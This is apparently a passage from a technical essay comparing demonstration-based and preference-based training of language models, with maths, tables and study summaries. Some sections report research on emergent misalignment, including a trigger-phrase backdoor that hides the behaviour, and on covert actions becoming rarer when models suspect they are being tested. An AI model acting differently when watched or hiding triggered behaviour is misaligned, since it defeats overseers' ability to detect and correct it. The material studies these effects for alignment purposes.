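Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned whether an imitator stays within its demonstrator's behaviour in the essay *Against mimicry*. A machine may be better than people at many things and still be unable to reproduce what a particular person does. Its closest imitation may then be useless. Suppose a robot is too clumsy to stack blocks as neatly as its demonstrator. Waving its arm convincingly over the table might look more like the demonstrator than slowly building a crooked tower, even though the user would prefer the tower. In a related essay, *Mimicry and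 meeting halfway*, Christiano suggested that the demonstrator adapt by showing behaviour that the machine can reproduce.

David Krueger raised a different objection in the 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* People plan, so a flexible model trained to predict their decisions may learn something like their planning, but it won't copy it exactly. If the errors are in the goals, the model will competently pursue the wrong ones, which could be more dangerous than making clumsy mistakes. The argument shows that this is possible, but not that it is likely. It assumes that training produces a planner and that the planner copies people's goals less accurately than their skill.

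### An imitator that defers when uncertain

Both objections concern imperfect copies. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that hands control back to the demonstrator when it does not know what the demonstrator would do. It starts with a list of possible demonstrator policies, each with a weight for how plausible it is, and works as follows:

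1. It updates the weights using only the actions that the demonstrator chose. It therefore avoids the self-delusion described earlier, in which a model treats its own guesses as evidence.
2. It keeps a set of top policies. A policy belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the more plausible ones.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any top policy gives to it.
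4. These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

In the following example, three policies differ about the color of the sky.

| Policy | Weight | "blue" | "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.2, the imitator ignores the third policy as too implausible. It answers "blue" 60% of the time and "grey" 10%, and asks for help the remaining 30%. With α = 0.05, it also considers the third policy, and asks for help 90% of the time. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious and gives the demonstrator more work.

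As long as the true policy π_D is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take an action by itself. An action that the demonstrator would never take therefore gets a probability of zero. If w is the initial weight of the true policy, it stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. Cohen and colleagues also prove that requests for help become rarer. With θ for the chance of asking at a given step and |A| for the number of possible actions,

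expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum is finite even though the process never ends, so θ must shrink towards zero. The last theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that any given event, such as a disaster, happens under the imitator. The bound depends on the event's probability under the demonstrator, and falls to zero as that probability does. Most theory of imitation learning covers tasks that restart after a failure, but these results hold even if there is only one attempt.

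The researchers illustrated the method with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The example had about half a million possible policies, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the expected requests, and no client left.

The theorems guarantee much less than the example shows. If all the policies begin with equal weight, the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The formula for disasters then limits their probability to less than 1 only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing one is below roughly e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). In practice, the formula is useful only for events that the demonstrator would never cause. The researchers call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether it can be improved.

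The guarantee also requires several conditions:

- The true demonstrator must be on the list. Cohen and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many settings.
- α must be well below w, which nobody knows in advance and which the researchers cannot say how to estimate.
- For the result on disasters, neither the world nor the demonstrator may react differently to an action because the imitator chose it. A contractor who has looked up a date breaks this condition by trusting their own date more than the model's.
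- The demonstrator must be available whenever the imitator asks, and must be safe to copy.

Ordinary SFT has no equivalent of the fourth step. A language model has to produce some token even when the demonstrations don't determine the answer. Cohen and colleagues cite robotics experiments that use a simpler version of the step, returning control to the demonstrator when several trained imitators disagree.

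### Narrow demonstrations and broad changes

A fine-tuned model's behaviour on prompts unlike its demonstrations depends on how it generalises, which can be surprising. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

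On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including dangerous advice and praise for AI control over humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions that the researchers chose in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure overstates how common the effect is.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Training on the same insecure code also did not have it when the user had asked for the code for a computer security class, although only the request, which made the response innocent, had changed. The original insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model trained to comply with them. In another version, the demonstrations contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. That model gave misaligned answers when the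 trigger was present and seemed normal without it, so a developer who did not know the phrase could miss the problem.

The model may have learned what sort of author would write such responses and then answered other questions as that author might. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) supports this interpretation. It identifies a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining data and that became more active after such fine-tuning. Strengthening this direction made a model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment.

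Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues offer a complementary explanation of why the change is broad. They trained models on bad medical advice and could confine the harm to medicine only by adding a penalty for changing their behaviour on other subjects. A broadly harmful model fitted the demonstrations with smaller parameter changes than one harmful only in medicine, so ordinary training tended to reach the broad solution first.

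Although the effect is broad, it can be fairly easy to reverse. In OpenAI's experiments, further fine-tuning on a few hundred good responses largely restored the model's original behaviour. Another method, inoculation prompting, is used during the original training. It adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, for example by requesting insecure code. Because the model is trained to produce the behaviour when asked for it, its behaviour in general is less likely to change. The developer removes the instruction after training. However, the developer can only write the instruction if they know what is wrong with the demonstrations.

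These results count against the safety claim in its simple form. Betley and colleagues adapted the insecure code from an earlier dataset of code generated with Claude, another language model. The 6,000 demonstrations contained only coding requests and code, yet the model trained on them praised AI control over humans and gave dangerous advice.

### Demonstrations that include reasons

The security class control and inoculation prompting both work by putting a reason for the response in the prompt. A developer can also put reasons in the response, hoping that a model that learns why a demonstrator refused one request will handle a different one correctly.

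In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Melody Guan and colleagues described an OpenAI method that gives a reasoning model a written safety policy to consult while answering. A judge that can also read the policy selects the best responses. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules without being shown them. They then train it further with reinforcement learning. Guan and colleagues reported that the resulting models resisted attempts to get around their safety training, even when those attempts took unfamiliar forms, such as other languages and encoded text.

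In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research used the method to reduce covert behaviour, such as secretly withholding information or breaking rules. They trained models to reason about a short set of principles against such behaviour, then tested them in situations unlike the training examples. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for the model o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

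Part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. The trained models more often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less likely. Both studies combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning, so neither shows how much the written reasons contributed. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune two copies of a model on the same final responses, one with the reasoning and one without, and compare them on prompts new to both.

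## Demonstrations compared with preferences

Most developers collect both demonstrations and preference judgments, so they need to know how much each contributes and when one can replace the other. Few experiments compare the two directly, and most of those also vary something else, such as who supplied the data.

### The information in one label

An observation provides −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the probability the learner gave it beforehand. A comparison has two outcomes, so it provides at most one bit on average. Human disagreement lowers this figure. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is the rate we would expect if each judged correctly 83.6% of the time, with independent errors. A judgment of that accuracy provides

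1 + 0.836 · log₂ 0.836 + 0.164 · log₂ 0.164 ≈ 0.36 bits

Ranking several responses at once provides more information than comparing two, but less than one bit per pair. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs but provides at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from the others.

Now take a demonstration of 200 tokens. If the model's average loss is 1 nat (1.44 bits) per token, the response provides about 289 bits, most of them about wording. The probability of a good response y is the probability that the model writes any good response, times the probability that it is y in particular, so

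bits in y = −log₂ P(good) − log₂ P(y | good)

Suppose it takes 289 bits to specify a demonstrated response, and one in a thousand of the model's own responses would be as good. Then about 10 of those bits concern quality, and the other 279 only distinguish this response from other good ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on all 289, and nothing in the data marks the 10 that concern quality. In a comparison, the model has usually written both responses, so the label concerns only which one the annotator preferred, though that preference can still depend on length or tone.

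Demonstrations become less informative relative to comparisons as the model improves. If half the model's responses are good, a demonstration provides one bit about quality in this sense, but if 90% are good, it provides only 0.15 bits. A comparison can still provide up to one bit about finer differences. But when only one response in a thousand is good, 99.8% of pairs contain no good response, and choosing the less bad one teaches the model little about what a good one looks like. This favours training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, as in InstructGPT.

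| | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the responses | A person or another model | Usually the model in training |
| What training assumes | The response is worth copying | A score for each response explains the choices |
| Main cost | Skilled writing, unless examples already exist | Reading and judging, often repeated as the model changes |
| Is bad behaviour shown? | No | Yes, but only relative to another response |

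The last row needs two qualifications. If both responses in a pair give dangerous advice, the milder one is still labeled as preferred. Methods that need bad examples but have only demonstrations label the model's own responses as worse, and some of those labels will be wrong. On the Harmless task described earlier, the SFT model scored higher on average than its demonstrator, GPT-4, so always labeling GPT-4's response as better would often be wrong on that task.

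### Four claimed advantages

The advantages that Sun and van der Schaar claim for demonstrations are less noise, no repeated querying, no preference model and better privacy.

Sun and van der Schaar are partly right that preference data is noisy. When one model writes both responses, they may be so similar that annotators choose almost at random. But their claim that demonstrations always have higher quality cannot be true in general. A contractor can write down a wrong date, and Sun and van der Schaar acknowledge that demonstrations can reflect the prejudices of their source. Random errors in comparisons tend to average out over many labels, but consistent errors do not, whether they come from demonstrators or annotators.

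In these experiments, GPT-4 was the source of the demonstrations' quality. The prompt asked it to complete a conversation between a human and an AI assistant, without any instructions about helpfulness or harm. GPT-4's helpful and harmless responses therefore came from its earlier training, in which OpenAI had used human preferences. The experiments show that developers can align a small model without collecting new preferences, but not that demonstrations can replace preferences altogether.

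Repeated querying of annotators is a drawback of preference data. As the model changes, old comparisons describe responses it no longer writes, whereas a good demonstration remains good. Developers can limit the querying by training a reward model once and using it in place of the annotators, and DPO usually works from a fixed set of pairs. Zeng and colleagues also describe demonstrations in their tutorial as typically more expensive to obtain than preferences, though this may not hold where people already produce good examples in the course of their work.

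Suppose that writing a response takes 20 minutes and comparing two responses takes 2 minutes. Ten comparisons then take as long as one demonstration and provide about 3.6 bits of information about quality. By the calculation above, the demonstration provides more only if fewer than one in twelve of the model's responses are already good.

The objection to preference models concerns the Bradley–Terry formula. Sun and van der Schaar's appendix says that this formula assumes Gaussian variation in each player's performance. That is a different model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927:

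P(A beats B) = Φ( (s_A − s_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Here s is a player's average performance, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Zeng and colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry follows from Gumbel noise instead. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, which gives the sigmoid. The mistake has little practical effect because the two curves nearly coincide when suitably scaled. A lead that gives A a 73% chance under Bradley–Terry gives about 72% under Thurstone's model.

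Sun and van der Schaar point out that some pairs of responses are harder to judge than others, but the usual formula gives the same chance of winning for a given difference in score, however hard the pair is to judge. They suggest dividing the difference by a learned measure of how uncertain the judgment is. A response that scores one point higher would then have a 73% chance of being preferred when that measure is 1, but only 56% when it is 4.

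A single score can also fail when people disagree. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three people rank three answers as follows.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose three people each rank three answers, and each has a different favourite. Two of them prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, learns the probability that people prefer one response to another without assuming that each response has a score, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Zeng and colleagues cite a summarisation experiment in which a model trained this way won 59.8% of comparisons against a model trained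 with RLHF. Demonstrations would not resolve the disagreement. If each person wrote their favourite answer, SFT would train the model to give each answer a third of the time, and the developer would still have to decide whose preference should count.

Some methods that use demonstrations, such as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, bring the Bradley–Terry assumption back. Zeng and colleagues show what happens if we limit the choice to two responses to which the starting model gives equal probability:

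π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)) = σ( (r_A − r_B) / β )

This is again the Bradley–Terry model, with the rewards divided by β. Neither SFT nor a judge trained only to classify where a response came from requires the assumption that preferences follow this model.

The privacy claim holds when an organisation already has suitable examples and trains its own model. A hospital could train on doctors' existing letters without showing patients' records to outside annotators. But its own doctors could also compare responses on the hospital's computers, so the advantage depends on who handles the data rather than on the type of label. Demonstrations also carry a privacy risk, because SFT raises the probability of the exact text in the examples, and the model may later reproduce it. Sun and van der Schaar sent their prompts to OpenAI's servers, so their experiments do not illustrate the privacy advantage.

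### Direct comparisons

In the most direct test, Sun and van der Schaar compared two scorers. One had learned from demonstrations, by distinguishing the SFT model's responses from the original model's, and the other was a conventional reward model trained on human preferences. Each scorer chose the best of n responses from the same SFT model, and GPT-4 compared the chosen responses.

| Task | Demonstration-based scorer wins | Ties | Preference-based scorer wins |
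|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpful | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

Both scorers improved on plain SFT responses. On the Helpful task, each won more than 93% of comparisons against SFT. On the Harmless task, the preference-based scorer won 48.6% of comparisons against SFT and lost 25.4%, a smaller margin than the demonstration-based scorer's. The demonstration-based scorer also had a higher average score from the separate "golden" reward model at n = 50 (2.33, compared with 2.06 for the preference-based scorer).

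The design favoured demonstrations in two ways. First, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and acted as the judge, so the demonstration-based scorer had indirectly learned what the judge would write. Second, the responses to be scored came from a model that had imitated GPT-4, while the human preferences were about other models' responses, so the preference-based scorer had to score less familiar text. The preference-based scorer still won on the Helpful task.

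GPT-4's role also confounds the DPO comparison described earlier, which used the same untuned settings for each method. A cleaner experiment would use GPT-4 both to write demonstrations and to choose the better response in each pair from the small model, at equal cost.

In its 2022 announcement *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI compared GPT-3, the SFT model and the final InstructGPT model on four measures besides overall preference, combining results across model sizes.

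| | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Hallucination (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 0.811 | 0.880 | 0.902 |

Training on preferences doubled the score on TruthfulQA, which training on demonstrations had slightly lowered. But it also more than doubled the hallucination rate, which still stayed well below GPT-3's. These results do not fit the simple account in which imitation teaches a model to fabricate and reinforcement learning corrects it. An annotator comparing two summaries may reward the fuller one without noticing an invented detail, which could explain the increase in hallucination.

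In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully selected demonstrations, without any preference data or reinforcement learning. In 65% of comparisons, human judges rated its responses as equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Against GPT-4, the figure was 43%. The researchers concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

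LIMA shows that a good pretrained model needs few demonstrations to become a usable assistant, but not that preferences add little, because the competing models also differed in pretraining and size. The number of examples also understates the amount of data. LIMA's demonstrations contain about 750,000 tokens, or about a million bits at 1.44 bits per token. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings could provide at most about 610,000 bits, even if every ranking covered nine responses.

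A handful of demonstrations can be enough when the aim is to match one person's writing. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues introduced DITTO, which needs fewer than ten demonstrations from a user. It treats each demonstration as better than the model's own responses, including those from earlier stages of training, and trains the model on the resulting pairs. In tests on emails, blog posts and news articles, its win rates were on average 19 percentage points higher than those of SFT, prompting with examples, and self-play methods. Conveying the same style through preferences would take many choices between generic drafts, and the user might never see one that resembled their own writing.

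Other studies compare how well SFT and reinforcement learning generalise. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to prompts unlike the training data, but made the model's responses much less varied. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. When the models were tested with these cards counting as 11, 12 and 13, reinforcement learning had improved their performance, while SFT had worsened it. However, the base model needed SFT before reinforcement learning would work, because without it the model did not follow the output format.

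*RL's Razor* (2025), by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, found that models lost less of their earlier ability under reinforcement learning than under SFT. The amount they forgot depended closely on how far training had moved them from the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. In a small controlled experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimize this divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So demonstrations do not have to cause more forgetting if they are close to what the model would already write.

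The card game and forgetting studies based rewards on correct answers rather than human preferences, so they are evidence about training on the model's own responses. Developers can also train this way with a reward inferred from demonstrations.

### Preference learning as a form of imitation

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that preference learning is itself imitation. The demonstrator, on their account, is the distribution of responses that annotators chose. The derivation begins with π_r, the ideal RLHF policy for a reward r when β is 1. To imitate the chosen responses, one can minimise the forward KL from their distribution to π_r. Leaving out terms that do not depend on r, the loss for a chosen response A is

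−r(A) + log Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)), summed over all responses y

The sum is too large to compute. Xiao and colleagues replace the starting model in it with a distribution that gives probability ½ to the chosen response A and ½ to the rejected response B. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

−r(A) + log( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ) = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss for training a reward model. The reinforcement learning step then minimises the reverse KL from the language model to π_r. RLHF therefore amounts to forward-KL imitation followed by reverse-KL distillation.

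The substitution matters more than one would expect from the derivation. Suppose the starting model gives three responses, A, B and C, equal probability, and annotators see each pair equally often. They prefer A to either of the others 80% of the time and are indifferent between B and C. Under Bradley–Terry, A's score is then log 4 higher than B's and C's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
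| Chosen responses | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| RLHF with β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| RLHF with β = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

SFT on the chosen responses would learn the distribution in the second row. RLHF generally extrapolates beyond it, shifting more probability toward the responses annotators preferred, especially when β is small. The two methods give the same result if only two responses are possible and β is 1.

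This also helps explain why SFT on preferred responses often achieves little. Even if annotators never made mistakes, choosing the better of two responses would move the distribution only as far as best-of-2 sampling does, about 0.19 nats. Sun and van der Schaar found a negligible improvement from such training, although the responses they used were written by other models.

Xiao and colleagues explain the gap between SFT and RLHF differently. They claim that the two methods would reach the same solution with unlimited data and computation, but differ in practice because SFT minimizes forward KL, which is mass-covering, and RLHF minimizes reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. The example shows that the solutions can differ even with unlimited data and computation, although the direction of the KL may also matter.

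Direct imitation learning (DIL) was tested by its developers on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They first fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses, then trained it further on the full pairs. The SFT model had already seen every chosen response, so the second stage added the rejected responses and the labels showing which response was chosen. DIL estimates how much more likely a response is among the chosen ones than under the starting model, without the Bradley–Terry assumption. The table shows win rates in percent, with GPT-4 as the judge.

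| Dataset | DPO against SFT | DPO against chosen responses | DIL against SFT | DIL against chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 71.2 | 57.6 | 75.5 | 60.3 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 69.3 | 59.4 | 73.3 | 65.0 |

The comparisons evidently gave the model information that the chosen responses alone did not, though additional training could account for part of the improvement. The trained models also beat the chosen responses more than half the time. An exact imitator would be expected to win about half the time, so even DIL did not simply copy the chosen responses.

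Preference training can also damage other abilities. On GSM8K, the arithmetic test, DPO lowered a Mistral model's accuracy from 28.1% to 21.8%, while DIL raised it to 32.2%. Xiao and colleagues noticed that DPO reduced the probability of the chosen responses along with that of the rejected ones. This can happen because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two. The choice of loss can therefore affect forgetting as much as the choice of data does.

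### When judging is easier than writing

Training a reward model and then optimizing the language model against it often works better than DPO, which is puzzling if both methods use the same comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that passing data through a reward model can only lose information. Sampling new responses from the language model adds no information, because no person has judged them.

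In theory, when the reward model is exactly as flexible as the language model, fitting a reward and then running reinforcement learning gives the same policy as DPO but takes an extra training stage. Suppose that every allowed reward has the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π in the set Π. Fitting such a reward to the comparisons minimizes the same loss as DPO, so it selects the same policy. Reinforcement learning on that reward then returns this policy.

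Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations and found most support for a gap between generation and verification. For many tasks, a simple rule can recognise a good response, while a policy that produces good responses is complicated. The reward model learns the simple rule from the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple rule, instead of all policies.

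Learning a rule for judging responses could take much less human data than learning the responses directly. Suppose there are 100 kinds of prompt, each with ten possible responses, and 16 possible rules for judging them. Identifying the right rule takes 4 bits, which four perfectly informative comparisons could provide. Identifying the right response to every kind of prompt takes about 332 bits, because there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. Once the learner knows the rule, it can find the right responses by trying them and scoring the results, which takes computation but no more human labels. A direct method could do equally well if its policies were limited to those that are best under one of the 16 rules, but finding those policies requires the same search.

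If the explanation is correct, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarisation. In one experiment, they made writing easier by asking for summaries of only two words. In another, they made judging harder by scoring summaries on their overlap with a particular human-written summary, which the judge would have to know to score correctly. Training on newly generated responses did not give its usual advantage over offline training in either case.

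The argument applies to any data from which a model can learn a simple rule for judging, including demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar also use it to defend reward models, since a judge only needs to find the boundary between good and bad responses. In their 2025 paper on learning rewards from demonstrations, Zeng and colleagues suggest that RLHF outperforms SFT because the reward model generalises and because the language model learns from its own responses. Both can hold without preference labels. Comparisons also provide pairs of responses whose main difference is the one the annotator noticed. A demonstration differs from the model's response in many ways, so the simplest rule that separates them may concern the author's style.

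In some alignment tasks, judging an answer is no easier than writing one. For example, an annotator needs the same source to check the date a bridge opened as to write it. Without that source, the annotator can only judge which answer sounds right, and reinforcement learning on those judgments would make the model better at producing answers that sound right.

### Learning from both types of data

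In the usual sequence, demonstrations determine where reinforcement learning starts, but do not affect the reward it optimises. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues describes a method that trains one reward model on both. Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF) maximises

γ · average of log π_r(y | x) over demonstrations + α · average of log σ(r(A) − r(B)) over preference pairs

Here π_r is the best policy for the reward r under the usual KL penalty, and the weights γ and α set how much each dataset counts. Training alternates between the reward model and the language model, as in the two-level method described earlier, but the reward model also trains on pairs in which people chose the winner.

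With γ = 0, the reward model no longer depends on the current language model, and the method becomes ordinary RLHF. With α = 0, the method learns from demonstrations alone. Zeng and colleagues expect the combination to help most when one dataset is much smaller than the other, because a reward model trained on a few comparisons can also learn from many demonstrations.

In the experiment described earlier, adding demonstrations to the preference data improved the reward model's average accuracy only slightly, and its accuracy on the most difficult conversations fell from 56.6% to 55.4%. The reward model trained on both also had more training data, so adding other data, such as more comparisons, might have produced part of the same improvement.

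Regularized preference optimization (RPO) is a combination that uses less compute. It omits the reward model and adds the SFT loss to the DPO loss, which can counteract the fall in probability that Xiao and colleagues observed. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a preferred response by 1 and that of the rejected one by 5. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51 even though the preferred response has become less likely. If that response is also among the demonstrations, its SFT loss rises by 1, which opposes the change. A related method, self-play with adversarial critic (SPAC), pairs each demonstration with one of the model's own responses and trains on these pairs together with the human comparisons.

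Demonstrations have the clearest advantage when the model seldom produces an acceptable response, or when the desired behaviour is so specific that sampling would rarely find it, such as writing emails in one person's style. They are also the natural choice when good examples already exist but collecting comparisons would require hiring annotators. They become less useful as the model's ability approaches that of its demonstrators. SFT on the work of a contractor who writes worse than the model can only make the model worse, but the same contractor may still be able to pick the better of two responses.

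Preferences are most useful in that later situation, provided the annotators can recognise quality and the model's responses differ enough to choose between. They also help a developer discourage a particular mistake that the model makes but no demonstration would contain. For example, a customer support company could first train a model on transcripts of its best staff, then ask the same staff to compare the model's answers to questions it often gets wrong.
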